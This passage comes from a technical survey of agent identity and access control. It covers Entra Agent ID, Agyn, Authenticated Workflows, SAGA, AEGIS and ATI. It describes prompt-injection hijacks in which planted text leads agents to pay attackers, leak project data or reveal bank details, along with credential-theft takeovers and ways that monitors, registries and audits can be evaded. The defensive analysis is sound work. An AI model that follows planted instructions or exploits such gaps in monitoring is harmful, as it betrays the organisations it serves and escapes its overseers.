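Deletion is slower because a background task removes the deleted blueprint's agents, and Microsoft warns that this task may run hours or days later. Its account of deletion doesn't make clear whether the agents can still get tokens in the meantime. They probably can't, because the deleted blueprint holds their only credentials, but disabling the blueprint first would remove the doubt. After the clean-up, an administrator who wants to restore everything must restore each agent separately.

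Microsoft Graph activity logs record an agent as an ordinary application, or as a user if it acted through a user account. Investigators therefore have to compare these logs with the sign-in logs to find out which entries came from agents.

### Blueprint credentials

Because the agents hold no credentials of their own, an attacker who breaks into one gains little lasting access. Stealing a blueprint's credential is much worse, since the attacker can then act as every agent made from that blueprint. A software vendor can publish one blueprint to many customers while keeping the credential in its own tenant, so a break-in at the vendor can expose agents in every customer's tenant.

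Datadog demonstrated this in June with two tenants, representing a company and its subsidiary. The attacker started with a hijacked Agent ID Administrator account at the company and added a credential to a blueprint that had no agents in the company's tenant. The subsidiary had one agent made from the same blueprint. That agent helped locked-out employees, so it could issue temporary passes that replace both a password and a second factor. Acting as that agent, the attacker issued a pass for the subsidiary's Global Administrator and signed in with it.

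The shared credential let the attacker into the second tenant, and the agent's permission to issue login passes for any user let the attacker take it over completely. Microsoft bars agents from the most powerful directory roles, including Global Administrator, but the demonstration bypassed this restriction because the agent could create a login for a person who held that role. Datadog also found that agents could still hold other powerful roles, such as Exchange Administrator.

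Microsoft warns against stored secrets for blueprints in production. It prefers managed identities, whose credentials Azure stores and rotates automatically, or certificates. Both options make existing credentials harder to steal, but neither would have stopped the attacker in the demonstration, who added a new credential. An alert on every new blueprint credential might have stopped the attack if someone had acted on it quickly. For an outside vendor's blueprint, the customer cannot see a credential until someone uses it and it appears in the sign-in logs. Datadog therefore recommends recreating such blueprints in the customer's own tenant where possible.

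The same arrangement can cause an outage without any attacker. If a blueprint's only credential expires, none of its agents can get new tokens.

Google Cloud, by contrast, gives each agent its own certificate, so a stolen key exposes only one agent. Entra ID's access tokens, unlike Google's, are generally bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Google's design still depends on a central authority, and anyone who controlled that authority could presumably issue a certificate for any agent. Microsoft's blueprints have a practical advantage in an emergency, because an administrator can cut off a whole class of agents by disabling one object.

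### An administrator role that reached too far

In February 2026, while Entra Agent ID was still in preview, the security company Silverfort found that the Agent ID Administrator role, which Microsoft intended only for managing agents and their blueprints, had far more power. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* explains that someone with this role alone could become the owner of almost any service principal in the tenant, including those of programs unrelated to agents. An owner can add a credential to a service principal and sign in as it. In Silverfort's demonstration, the chosen service principal had the Global Administrator role, so someone assigned to manage agents could have taken over the tenant.

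Silverfort thinks the cause was the decision to build agent identities on service principals. The role let its holders change the owners of agent identities, but the system apparently didn't check that the target was an agent. Microsoft's admin centre also didn't mark the role as privileged, although the documentation did, so companies might have assigned it with too little scrutiny.

Few companies had assigned the role at that point. About 99% of the customer tenants that Silverfort examined had at least one privileged service principal, and slightly more than half used agent identities. Silverfort sells identity security, and its customers may be unrepresentative, but the 99% figure suggests that an attacker who obtained the role would usually have found a worthwhile target.

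Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 26 March, finished rolling out a fix on 9 April and paid a bounty. The role can no longer change the owners of service principals that don't belong to agents.

The fix left the role's considerable intended powers intact. Datadog's demonstration two months later relied only on the role's legitimate ability to add credentials to blueprints. Under Microsoft's *AI Admin RBAC updates*, AI Administrators can also add and delete agents' credentials. They cannot approve new application permissions for Microsoft Graph, but they could apparently add a credential to an agent that already has such permissions. Red Canary, another security company, warns that an attacker who hijacks an owner's account can authenticate as the agents it owns, whatever directory roles the owner has.

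Companies can limit these risks by giving the roles to few people and by using Privileged Identity Management, a Microsoft service that activates a role for a limited time when someone needs it. The risk grows when one administrator covers several tenants. A preview feature allows this by letting consultancies and large companies manage agents across many tenants from one console. Microsoft restricts each administrator to the tenants and actions that their delegated role covers, so a hijacked account can do more damage if its role is broad.

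### Entra ID and Microsoft itself

In NIST's terms, Entra ID is the policy decision point for every agent that relies on its tokens. An intruder with the Global Administrator role could remove the policies that restrict agents, and could also reach Microsoft Intune, which manages the company's laptops and phones. A mistake can also affect the whole fleet, since a single policy can block tokens for all agents acting under their own identities. Microsoft recommends first running new policies in report-only mode, which logs what they would have done but doesn't enforce them.

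An outage of Entra ID would probably stop a fleet gradually. Agents could not get new tokens, but those with valid tokens could keep using resources that validate tokens locally. If tokens lasted as long as the ones in Datadog's tests, most work would stop within about an hour. Administrators might be unable to disable an agent during that hour, because the instruction also goes through Entra ID. Microsoft's general measures for keeping sign-in available may reduce the disruption, but its guide to Conditional Access for agents doesn't discuss outages.

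Customers also depend on Microsoft to run all this correctly. The flaw Silverfort found was in the shared platform, so customers could not have fixed it themselves, and Microsoft's fix protected all of them at once. An intruder who obtained Entra ID's signing keys could forge tokens that pass the payment service's checks. The customer's best protection would be a limit that doesn't depend on the token, such as a daily cap that the payment service itself places on payments.

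This dependence now extends to agents that run elsewhere. In November Microsoft began giving Entra identities to agents on platforms from Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and it expected to finish in December. A company can then manage them all in one register and apply common policies. But revoking an agent's Entra identity blocks its access only to resources that rely on Entra ID. If the agent also has an Amazon credential for a database, someone has to revoke that separately at Amazon.

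## Central registry, local checking: Agyn and Authenticated Workflows

Entra ID makes one decision when it issues a token, and an agent can then use that token for nearly an hour. Agyn, Authenticated Workflows and SAGA, three designs from 2025 and 2026, also keep a central registry but do more of the checking close to each agent.

### Agyn's separate containers

In *Agyn*, Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe an open-source platform that their company built to run large numbers of agents. Each new conversation starts a separate instance of an agent, which works for one user on one task. The instances run on Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, which are isolated software packages with their own files and processes. Kubernetes groups containers into pods. In Agyn, an agent's pod has a separate container for the agent and for each MCP server, a program that connects the agent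 to a tool.

Containers in the same pod can exchange messages over a shared internal connection, the loopback interface, but cannot see one another's files or processes. Agyn can therefore put each secret only in the container that needs it. If Maria's invoice agent ran on Agyn, the bank's API key would be in the payment tool's container. The agent could ask the tool to pay a bill but could not read the key.

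A central service, the Orchestrator, starts each agent instance by looking up its secrets, requesting an identity and having Kubernetes create the pod. The identity is an x509 certificate, the same kind that websites use, and is unique to that instance. Connections from the agent to the platform's services use mutual TLS, so the agent proves its identity before any application code runs. The Gateway reads the identity from the connection and passes it along with each subsequent call, so every service in the chain can identify the agent that made the request. After five minutes without activity, the Orchestrator stops the pod and deletes the identity, but keeps the agent's files and conversation history for the next instance.

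One set of rules limits each agent to the services it needs. Another uses people's roles as owners, maintainers or participants to determine who may configure each agent and who may interact with it. Only the participants in a conversation can open it.

Companies define their agents in Terraform, a tool that describes infrastructure in text files, so a colleague can review a change to an agent's prompt, tools or secrets before it takes effect. This makes it easy to require a second person's approval for fleet-wide changes, a safeguard the six agencies didn't ask for. But administrators can also manage access and secrets through a web console, so a company would have to control that route too.

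### A hijacked agent and a compromised tool

If the tiny print in an invoice hijacks the agent, the attacker can direct it to read the conversation and its working files, and to call the tools in its pod. The attacker can't reach the bank's key or any service that the rules don't list. But the payment tool will still use its key for the hijacked agent, so the attacker can have money sent to another account without seeing the key. Benkovich and Valkov conclude that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials or reach unauthorised services. That is plausible for secrets in the tool containers, but it doesn't cover misuse of services that the agent is allowed to use.

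The hijacking can also outlast the instance, because the next instance gets a new certificate but keeps the old files. If the attacker had the agent save an instruction in its workspace, the next instance could follow it. Agents can also start conversations with other agents, so the instruction could spread.

Now suppose an attacker takes over a minor tool, such as a currency converter, but not the agent itself. In the six agencies' procurement scenario, such an attacker gained all the agent's privileges. In Agyn, the attacker gets only the converter's own secret, if it has one, and cannot read the agent's files or the payment tool's key.

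Some indirect routes remain. The converter's answers go to the model, so they can carry a prompt injection. The converter can also send messages to the payment tool over the loopback interface, and Benkovich and Valkov don't describe tools checking who is calling them. Containers in a pod normally share one network address, and Agyn's pods reach the platform through a common proxy, so the converter might also be able to send requests under the agent's identity.

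Benkovich and Valkov report no attack tests that would settle this. Their evaluation is a table comparing five platforms on seven features, and only Agyn has all seven. They acknowledge that Agyn still lacks hard spending caps and that they have not yet extended its rules about people's roles to more of the platform.

### Signing every call

*Authenticated Workflows*, by Mohan Rajagopalan of MACAW Security and Vinay Rao of ROOST, protects the calls between components instead of separating the components. Every call to a model, tool or data source carries a signature, which the receiver checks. Maria's payment would go through four phases.

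During registration, the agent and each of its tools receive an identifier and a key pair, and a central registry stores the public keys. During signing, the agent's software puts the payment details, the policy's name and a sequence number into a message and signs it with the agent's private key. During verification, the payment tool's own enforcement point looks up the agent's public key, checks the signature, confirms that nobody has substituted another policy, and tests the call against the rules. Changing the amount would invalidate the signature, and a replayed message would have an old sequence number. Finally, during attestation, the tool signs the result, and the signed record becomes part of the session's history.

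"Attestation" here means proof that a step finished, not evidence of what software is running. A policy can require this proof before allowing the next step. For example, the company could refuse any payment that lacks a signed record from a tool that checks account numbers against an approved list. This would stop the doctored invoice. The agent's signature alone would not stop it, because a hijacked agent's keys remain valid.

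The enforcement point is either a library inside the program it guards or a separate process beside it. A library shares memory with code that an attacker may control, so the design depends on the attacker being unable to alter or bypass the library. If an attacker does this on the agent's side, the payment tool's enforcement point still checks the call.

### Policies that can only narrow

The rules are in a language called MAPL. A company, a department and a team can each write a policy, and so can the owner of a resource. The enforcement point combines all those that apply by taking their intersection. If a policy consists of allowed operations R, denied operations D and constraints C, two policies combine as follows:

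P₁ ∩ P₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, D₁ ∪ D₂, the stricter of C₁ and C₂)

Both policies must allow an operation. If the company caps payments at $1,000 and the finance department caps them at $500, the limit is $500. Rajagopalan and Rao prove that adding a policy can never widen what an agent may do, so a team cannot grant itself anything the company denies.

The same property has a drawback, because a missing policy in MAPL adds no constraints. If the policy store failed to return the finance department's rules, the limit would rise to $1,000 without an error. Cedar's default is safer in this respect because a missing permission leads to a refusal.

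Rajagopalan and Rao also claim that MAPL needs only about log M + N policies for M users and N resources, compared with M × N rules in a conventional system. The logarithm seems to describe the depth of the organisation, not the number of policies. In a company of 4,096 people where every group splits into eight, each person sits below four levels of groups, so a check has few policies to combine. But the company has 585 groups, and each may need its own policy. The total is still far below M × N.

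### 174 test cases

The evaluation covers 11 attack patterns, including prompt injection, stolen tokens, rogue tools and confused deputies, with variants across several agent frameworks making up 174 test cases. The system caught every attack and raised no false alarms. Rajagopalan and Rao also recreated two real attacks, one on OpenAI's Atlas browser and one on a GitHub MCP server, that used planted text containing instructions to steal credentials. In the Atlas case, a policy that denied access to credential files blocked the theft regardless of the model's output.

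These results are good evidence that the enforcement points apply their rules correctly. They are weaker evidence of how safe a company would be, because the experimenters presumably wrote the policies with the attacks in mind. A company would have to think of forbidding access to credential files before an attacker tried to read them. Rajagopalan and Rao did not separately test attacks that spread between agents, which matter most for a fleet. For those, they rely on a proof that the enforcement points are independent of each other.

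Checking calls locally adds little overhead, so performance is no reason to leave the checking to one central gateway. Signing a call takes about 0.10 milliseconds and verifying it about 0.09. The whole check takes less than a millisecond for a tool on the same machine, while a call to a model or a remote service takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. An optional check in which another language model judges the request adds 150 to 500 milliseconds.

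### SAGA's contact policies and limited tokens

*SAGA*, short for "Security Architecture for Governing AI Agentic Systems" (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), covers agents that belong to different people, such as Alice's calendar agent trying to arrange a meeting with Bob's. Users register their agents with a central Provider, which stores each agent's address, public keys and contact policy.

The contact policy lists which agents may make contact and how many one-time keys each may have. In an example from Syros and colleagues, a policy allots 15 keys to Alice's calendar agent, 10 to any calendar agent at her company and 25 to any agent there. Alice's calendar agent matches all three rules but gets 15 keys because the most specific rule applies. An agent that matches no rule gets none.

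Bob generates the one-time key pairs, uploads the public keys to the Provider and leaves the private keys with his agent. When Alice's agent asks to make contact, the Provider checks Bob's policy, hands over one public key and deducts it from her allowance. The two agents then use Diffie–Hellman key exchange to agree on a secret. Let a be Bob's one-time private key and b the private key of Alice's agent. The matching public keys are gᵃ and gᵇ, calculated modulo a large prime. Bob's agent raises gᵇ to the power a, Alice's agent raises gᵃ to the power b, and both get the same secret, gᵃᵇ. Someone who sees only the public keys cannot feasibly calculate this secret.

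Bob's agent uses a key derived from this secret to encrypt a token, which specifies who may use it, when it expires and how many requests it covers. Alice's agent attaches the token to each message, and Bob's agent checks it. The Provider is not involved again until the token runs out. If Bob removes Alice's agent from his contact list before then, Alice's agent cannot get another key and can no longer use its current token.

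Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) summarise a formal analysis of the protocol in their slides for the NDSS security conference, also titled *SAGA*. They modelled the protocol in Verifpal and ProVerif, programs which search for attacks by someone who can intercept and invent messages but cannot break the cryptography. They proved that registration and communication between agents are authentic, and that the communication stays secret. These properties concern who is talking and who can listen, so they don't establish that the Provider applies Bob's policy.

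The researchers also built eight adversaries. Seven failed, including one that reused another agent's token and one that tried to register copies of itself. The eighth had a valid token and succeeded until the token expired. The slides list it among the attacks SAGA mitigates, which is accurate if mitigation means limiting the damage.

Registering an agent took the Provider about 213 milliseconds, a one-time step. With two agents and the Provider spread across three continents and ten requests per token, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each task, less than 0.6% of the quickest task's running time. That share grows as models get faster. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) used newer models and a more widely distributed Provider in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, and SAGA added 0.323 seconds, about 3.5% of the time a calendar task took.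 Oprea and Nita-Rotaru also worked on SAGA's original design.

SAGA doesn't aim to stop prompt injection, and an agent with permission to contact another agent can still do harm. In one demonstration by Laws and colleagues, a malicious agent asked Bob's agent for his travel expenses and bank account number, supposedly for reimbursement, and Bob's agent supplied both.

### When the registry lies, leaks or goes offline

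All three designs depend on their central components. For Agyn and Authenticated Workflows, the answers below follow from the architecture, because neither evaluation tested these failures.

| | Agyn | Authenticated Workflows | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The centre lies | Services accept a false identity passed on by the Gateway | Every enforcement point accepts false keys or incomplete policies | Agents make forbidden contacts, and revoked agents stay active |
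| The centre leaks | An intruder in the Orchestrator can obtain the tools' secrets | Public keys do little harm, but any stored copies of private keys would do a lot | Passwords, email addresses and one-time keys get out |
| The centre goes offline | No new instances start, and running agents lose the platform's services | Calls continue only where enforcement points have copies of the keys and policies | Agents use their current tokens but cannot get new ones |
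| Tests | None | None among the 11 attack patterns | Lies, leaks and targeted denial of service, in the later study |

*Authenticated Workflows* proves that a compromised enforcement point doesn't weaken the others. The proof assumes a trusted control plane, because every enforcement point gets its public keys and policies from there. An intruder who replaced the invoice agent's public key in the registry with their own could sign payments that every enforcement point would accept. The policy store uses Merkle trees, structures of linked hashes that would expose a secret edit to stored records but not a bad rule entered with an administrator's account.

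SAGA offers more protection against false keys. Bob signs his agent's address and keys himself, and a separate certificate authority vouches for his signature, so the Provider cannot substitute other keys on its own. In the prototype, however, the certificate authority runs as part of the Provider. An intruder who controlled both could presumably vouch for false keys.

The original SAGA study assumed that the Provider might snoop but would follow the protocol. Laws and colleagues dropped that assumption and carried out 16 attacks from inside a compromised Provider. In one, the Provider discarded a user's request to revoke an agent but reported success. In another, it approved a contact that the policy forbade. It also saved a user's password for the attacker, and handed over all of an agent's one-time keys at once, which allowed a malicious agent to start new sessions later without asking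 again. Some attacks only denied service, for instance by deleting an agent's one-time keys so that nobody could reach it, but none of the 16 took the whole Provider offline.

To handle ordinary outages, Syros and colleagues propose running several copies of the Provider with Raft, a method for keeping replicas consistent. With 2f + 1 replicas, the system keeps working if any f of them fail. The slides give throughput for three and five replicas, and a capacity of about 270 million agents when the database is split into seven parts. Laws and colleagues found no replication in the published code and had to build it themselves. During an outage, Bob could still shut down his agent on his own device, because that requires no central system.

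Raft can handle replicas that crash, but not compromised replicas that send false information. Laws and colleagues therefore also tested byzantine fault tolerance, in which enough replicas must agree on each operation to outvote the compromised ones. It needs 3f + 1 replicas to withstand f compromised ones. Throughput fell to about 1% of SAGA's for the most common requests. The delay of about 2.5 seconds per task was easier to accept, because the models themselves took 8 to 34 seconds. This method protects against false decisions but not leaks, because a compromised replica can still copy the data it holds.

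Auditing is much cheaper and kept about 85% of the throughput, with audits making up a quarter of the load. An auditor poses as an ordinary user, registers two agents whose policies forbid contact, and tries to connect them. It also revokes an agent and checks whether it can still reach it. If the Provider cheats on a fraction α of requests and the auditor runs m checks every δ seconds, each certain to expose cheating on that request, the expected time to detection is

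δ / (1 − (1 − α)ᵐ)

With four checks every 15 seconds, a Provider that cheats on 30% of requests is caught after about 20 seconds on average, and one that cheats on 0.1% after about an hour. The formula assumes that the Provider cheats without regard to whom it affects. An intruder who only wants to keep one revoked agent running can treat everyone else honestly, and general audits will never detect it. The agent's owner would have to test that revocation directly.

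A verifier compares the requests that reach the Provider with the changes in the Provider's database. In tests, it caught every attack after a short delay, and the system kept about 95% of its throughput with monitoring on. The verifier has to read decrypted traffic, including users' passwords, so it is one more central component that can leak.

Laws and colleagues also propose a hybrid that uses byzantine fault tolerance for the most sensitive agents and monitors the rest. When one of the registry's ten parts had this protection, the average delay was about twice SAGA's. Splitting the registry also limits an intruder in one part to roughly a tenth of the records. All the parts still belong to one Provider, though, and designs without a common root try to avoid that dependence.

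## Attestation and federated trust without a single root

Two designs from November 2026 don't rely entirely on a trusted registry. *Attestation is All You Need* continuously collects evidence of what each agent does, although a central service still judges that evidence. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) gives each organisation its own certificate authority (CA), with no common authority above them. ATI also uses attestation, but it attests something different.

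### What attestation proves

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) divides attestation among three parties. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises it, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to grant access. Suppose the payment service accepts only an approved version of Maria's invoice agent. The agent's machine hashes the agent's program and signs the hash with a key that the program cannot reach. The verifier compares this hash with that of the approved version, and the payment service admits the agent if the hashes match.

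The strongest evidence comes from a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the hardware's owner cannot look into. According to *AI Identity* (2026), it can prove that an agent is running specific, unmodified code in an uncompromised environment, and can tie that code to a particular answer. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), the hardware signs a hash of the program that contains a safety filter, along with a hash of the input and the response, so users can check that the filter ran when the agent produced that response.

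Attestation doesn't prove that anyone wants the agent's next action, since a prompt injection can change what the agent does without changing the program's hash. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the evidence can also become outdated, because an attester's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence. An attacker who compromises the part of the machine that takes the measurements can forge them.

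*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that verifiers should also check what an agent may do, including its tools, data access and behavioural limits. This check would expose an agent with excessive permissions, but not one that misuses the permissions it needs.

### The hijacked agent with valid credentials

*Attestation is All You Need*, by Jie Li and colleagues at Texas Tech University and Nvidia, deals with such misuse in supercomputing centres. Research groups there share machines and storage, and AI agents are beginning to analyse data and steer simulations.

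In a hypothetical case, a researcher belongs to three projects and starts an agent to analyse genomics data for one of them. The agent inherits the researcher's login and file permissions, so it can read data from all three projects. An attacker has hidden an instruction in one of the data files. The agent reads the instruction, collects files from another project and sends them out.

The usual defences all miss this. The agent's credentials and permissions are valid, as they were with Maria's doctored invoice. The agent can put the stolen data in a prompt to its own language model, over an encrypted connection that the centre has to allow, so network monitors and leak-prevention tools register only ordinary traffic. The attacker still has to collect the data at the other end, perhaps by making the agent use the attacker's own account with the model's provider. Software that looks for unusual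 behaviour detects nothing odd, because the agent is reading files and submitting jobs, which is its job. A sandbox offers limited protection because the agent needs files, tools and a network connection to do that job.

These checks establish who the agent is and what its account may do, but not whether its task calls for the action. Li and colleagues conclude that the centre must keep comparing the agent's behaviour with its approved task. They don't expect to prevent every injection, because attackers have too many routes, including temporary folders shared with other people's jobs and compromised tools. Several hijacked agents can also split a theft into steps that each look harmless.

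The argument is sound, although narrower permissions would have helped in this example. An agent with a login for only one project could not have read the other two, but it could still have leaked the genomics data it was there to analyse.

### Binding an agent to its task

Li and colleagues built AEGIS, a system that attests an agent's behaviour. Before the agent starts, AEGIS compiles a profile of what the agent's task requires. The profile covers the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, how much data it may move, how long it may run, and whether it may share data with other agents. A person can write the profile from scratch or from a template, or a language model can infer it from the task description.

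AEGIS signs the profile and binds it to the job's number in Slurm, the software that schedules work on many supercomputers. An attacker therefore cannot substitute a more permissive profile. The researcher's login keeps the same permissions, but the agent using it must stay within the profile's limits for that job.

On each machine, a collector uses probes in the operating system's kernel to record the files the agent opens, the programs it starts, its connections and how much data it moves. Every second, the collector signs a report and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing to a location that another reads from soon after. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent, removes its access to shared files, suspends the job, or ends it and revokes the credentials.

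### Four attacks on AEGIS

The researchers ran four kinds of attack three times each on one 256-core machine. With reports every second, AEGIS caught all 12 attacks in the first report after the injection, and the median delay was about half a second. The attacks began midway between reports, so the delay depended on the reporting interval. It fell to 50 milliseconds with reports every 100 milliseconds and rose to five seconds with reports every ten seconds. At the one-second interval, the verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's capacity.

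The agents had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes by the time AEGIS raised the alarm. Even 50 bytes can hold a password, and an agent sending at one gigabit per second could move about 60 megabytes in half a second. AEGIS contains a theft after it begins, so a centre would still need to block access to its most sensitive files in advance.

In a separate simulation, a leak-prevention tool, file auditing and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four attacks. Software that analysed each agent separately caught none. AEGIS caught all four, but removing any one of its specialised checks let one attack through, so a new kind of attack might well need another check. Without its check for known injection phrases, which is off by default, AEGIS missed the attack through a compromised tool.

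AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions, but with so few actions the true rate could be as high as 7%. The simulated overhead rose from 1.1% with ten agents to 4% with 500.

Li and colleagues accept that AEGIS is only as good as its profiles. They call an overly permissive profile a policy problem, not a flaw in the verifier, and recommend human review where security matters most. The distinction is fair, but good profiles are hard to write for the same reason least privilege is hard to apply to agents. AEGIS also assumes that the kernel, collector, scheduler and verifier are trustworthy. An intruder who compromised the verifier could presumably approve every hijacked agent or terminate every job. Li and colleagues say that a single verifier isn't their final design for systems with thousands of machines.

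### ATI's five planes

ATI is for agents that belong to different organisations. Each organisation has its own certificate authority, called an AgentCA, which issues certificates to that organisation's agents. The organisations exchange the public keys of these authorities, but each keeps its own rules, approved software and logs. Nguyen and Husain tested ATI with simulated organisations whose agents handled student records.

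Suppose one university's agent asks another's for a student's record. The request passes through five planes, or layers of checks:

- **Identity.** The agent signs the request. Its identifier is a hash of its public key, so it cannot choose someone else's.
- **Trust.** A member authority must have issued the certificate, and each authority may vouch only for its own organisation. ATI also rejects expired certificates and revoked partners.
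- **Attestation.** The model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) must match the approved versions.
- **Policy.** ATI checks every database read and write. Another organisation may read records but never change them, nobody may process the same transaction twice, and the financial-aid office releases only one record at a time.
- **Accountability.** Each allowed action goes into a signed log, where every entry includes a hash of the previous one. This plane blocks nothing, but it flags requests that combine private data from two offices.

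### Adding the planes one at a time

The researchers tried 14 attacks on agents running five older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran five wordings of each attack three times per model, for 75 trials per attack. A panel of five judge models decided whether the agents had stopped the attack. The researchers then added one plane at a time and repeated the trials.

| Planes in force | Attacks stopped | Main improvements from the new plane |
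|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | |
| Identity | 49% | Outsider without credentials, from 20% to 100% |
| Identity and trust | 61% | Certificate from an unknown authority, from 56% to 100%; compromised partner, from 37% to 93% |
| Identity, trust and attestation | 76% | Substituted model, from 0% to 100%; altered system prompt, from 27% to 100% |
| All four blocking planes | 84% | Repeated transaction, from 15% to 75%; change ordered by another organisation, from 16% to 71% |

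Nguyen and Husain ran three of the attacks only without defences and at the step that stops them, so they inferred some of the values in the totals. For the other 11 attacks, the rate rose from 40% to 80%. Some early trials may also have scored empty replies from models that had reached their usage limits, which makes the starting figure less reliable.

The 84% is an average over a chosen list of attacks, and one of the planes was designed to stop most of them, so it doesn't predict what share of real attacks ATI would block. The model substitution case is the best evidence for attestation, because the new model did its job normally and nothing else revealed the change.

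The result for prompt injection barely changed, from 51% to 52%. The hijacked agent has the right key, certificate, model, tools and system prompt, so it passes the first three planes. ATI would still block a forbidden database write, but the injection in this test was only an instruction to output a particular word. Nguyen and Husain treat injection as a separate problem of untrusted data. Two models never resisted it, while another resisted 93% of the time, so results from one model are a poor guide to a mixed fleet. ATI also stopped only 32% of attempts to combine private data from two offices, because a legitimate task can look exactly the same.

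The experiment tested only part of the attestation design. In the full design, an agent's token lists its approved model, tools and system prompt, and each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running now. The receiving organisation compares the two. The released software supports this, but the experiment ran in a single process and checked only the first agent that a request reached. The report also comes from the calling agent's host, so a compromised host can falsify it.

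The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, and agents completed 92% of ordinary tasks with ATI, compared with 91% without it.

### A stolen authority key

ATI's simulation had eight organisations with five agents each. Suppose an intruder copies the signing key of a certificate authority that some of these 40 agents rely on.

With a single root, everyone checks certificates against the same root keys, as in SPIFFE's *Deploying a Nested SPIRE Architecture*. An intruder with the root's key can impersonate all 40 agents, whereas under federation an intruder with one organisation's key can only impersonate that organisation's five agents or invent new ones in its name.

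| | Root key stolen | One federated authority's key stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Existing agents the intruder can impersonate | 40 | 5 |
| Organisations that may accept a forged agent | 8 | 8 |
| Agents that need new certificates | 40 | 5 |
| Who must stop trusting the old key | All 8 organisations, after the root's operator replaces it | The victim and its 7 partners, each separately |

Federation therefore limits whom the intruder can impersonate, but the intruder may still deceive any of the other seven organisations. The damage there depends on what each organisation allows the victim's agents to do. In ATI, those agents could read records but not change them.

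This containment depends on restricting each authority to its own names. SPIFFE forbids merging different domains' keys into one set, since any domain could then forge another's identities. Web browsers did not restrict authorities this way in 2011, when an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued hundreds of fraudulent certificates. Attackers used some of them to intercept the traffic of Gmail users in Iran. A single root can provide similar containment by giving each organisation a subordinate authority restricted to its own names, although theft of the root's key would still expose everyone.

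To recover from a stolen root key, the operator must send a new key to every enforcement point and issue 40 new certificates. SPIFFE recommends publishing new keys three to five update intervals before using them, but an emergency leaves no time for that. If the operator removes the old key immediately, legitimate work stops until the replacements arrive, but leaving it in place lets the intruder continue.

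Under federation, each partner has to fetch the victim's new list of keys and pass it to its own enforcement points. SPIFFE suggests checking for updates every five minutes if the publisher sets no interval. An example in the standard uses 28 days, and a partner on that schedule could accept forged certificates for up to four weeks. Short-lived keys reduce this risk. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists a default lifetime of 24 hours for an authority key in SPIRE, so a copied key should stop working within a day if the intruder has lost access to the server.

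If the intruder also controls the server that publishes the list, partners will fetch whatever keys the intruder puts there. All seven partners then have to delete the victim's keys themselves, which also cuts off the victim's honest agents. ATI's experiment tested only this kind of revocation.

Nguyen and Husain argue that a flat federation is still safer, because a compromised authority gains no power over other organisations' names. They acknowledge that ATI cannot detect a stolen key, that members must distribute revocations consistently, and that they haven't measured how long recovery takes.

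### Revoking a chain of delegations

Revocation is also difficult when no key has leaked and one organisation withdraws a task. Suppose Maria's invoice agent delegates to a checking agent, which delegates to an agent at the bank. If Maria's company withdraws the first delegation and searches only its own records, it stops the checking agent but does not stop the bank's agent.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, replayed 1,960 such withdrawals from test workflows. Searching within one organisation missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed into another. Revoking everything further down the chain is also wrong, because another manager may have independently authorised the same checking agent. For a network of delegations G and a withdrawn link e, the agents that should lose authority are

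reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of agents connected by valid delegations to an original source of authority. The formula selects the agents that were connected before the withdrawal but not after it. VERA lets a recipient check this set from signed records without contacting a central service.

VERA doesn't deliver notice that an agent's authority has changed. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating how many actions an agent could take on outdated authority by adding the credential's lifetime to the delivery delay, then multiplying by the agent's rate of work. An agent making ten requests a minute, with a one-hour credential and a five-minute delay, could make 650 such requests. Shorter lifetimes reduce this number but require more frequent renewal, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes as a poor fit for long-running agents.

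### The costs of federation

SPIFFE's *Scaling SPIRE* recommends federation when deployments need several roots, for instance when an organisation's divisions have different administrators. Each root adds a signing key to protect. SPIFFE's trust relationships also run in one direction, so eight organisations that all trust one another need 56 of them. Each relationship has settings that an attacker could change, such as the address from which a partner fetches keys.

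Because each organisation writes its own policies, the same permission can come to mean different things. One university might think that permission to read a student's record covers grades, while another includes financial aid. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists agreement on such meanings as an open research problem, particularly for tasks described in ordinary language.

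Auditing is also harder because an agent's chain of actions may cross four or five organisations, none of which can assemble or verify the whole record alone. ATI's simulation avoided this problem by using one shared log. ATI also signs log entries with the authority's key, so an intruder who steals that key can forge agents and rewrite the record of what they did. Nguyen and Husain suggest using independent witnesses or anchoring the log outside the organisation, but have built neither.

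Organisations that have never dealt with each other also need a way to find each other's keys. IETF's *WIMSE Trust Domain Discovery* (2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body, proposes a common method but deliberately leaves open whether an unfamiliar organisation deserves trust. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) instead gives agents two certificates, one from a private authority for use within their own organisation and one that traces back to a public authority for use outside it. This makes it easier for agents from unfamiliar organisations to verify each other, but a compromise of the public authority could again expose agents in every organisation that relies on it.

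## Experiments with AI at the centre and defences in each agent

In most of the designs so far, ordinary software makes the access decisions and has to restrain the AI models. Some researchers now want AI models to make those decisions too. Rose and colleagues anticipated this in 2020 in Section 5.7 of NIST's SP 800-207, which covers software agents that work with the policy engine and policy administrator, sometimes in place of a human administrator. They called how these agents should prove their identity "an open issue".

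Rose and colleagues thought the biggest risk was that the software would mistake harmless activity for an attack or an attack for normal activity. They recommended retuning it regularly to reduce both errors. An attacker might also trick a software administrator into granting access, or steal its credentials and impersonate it. Software may be easier to impersonate than a human administrator, because it sometimes needs only an API key where a person needs a second factor. The question of identity was still open when Booth and colleagues proposed their project in February 2026.

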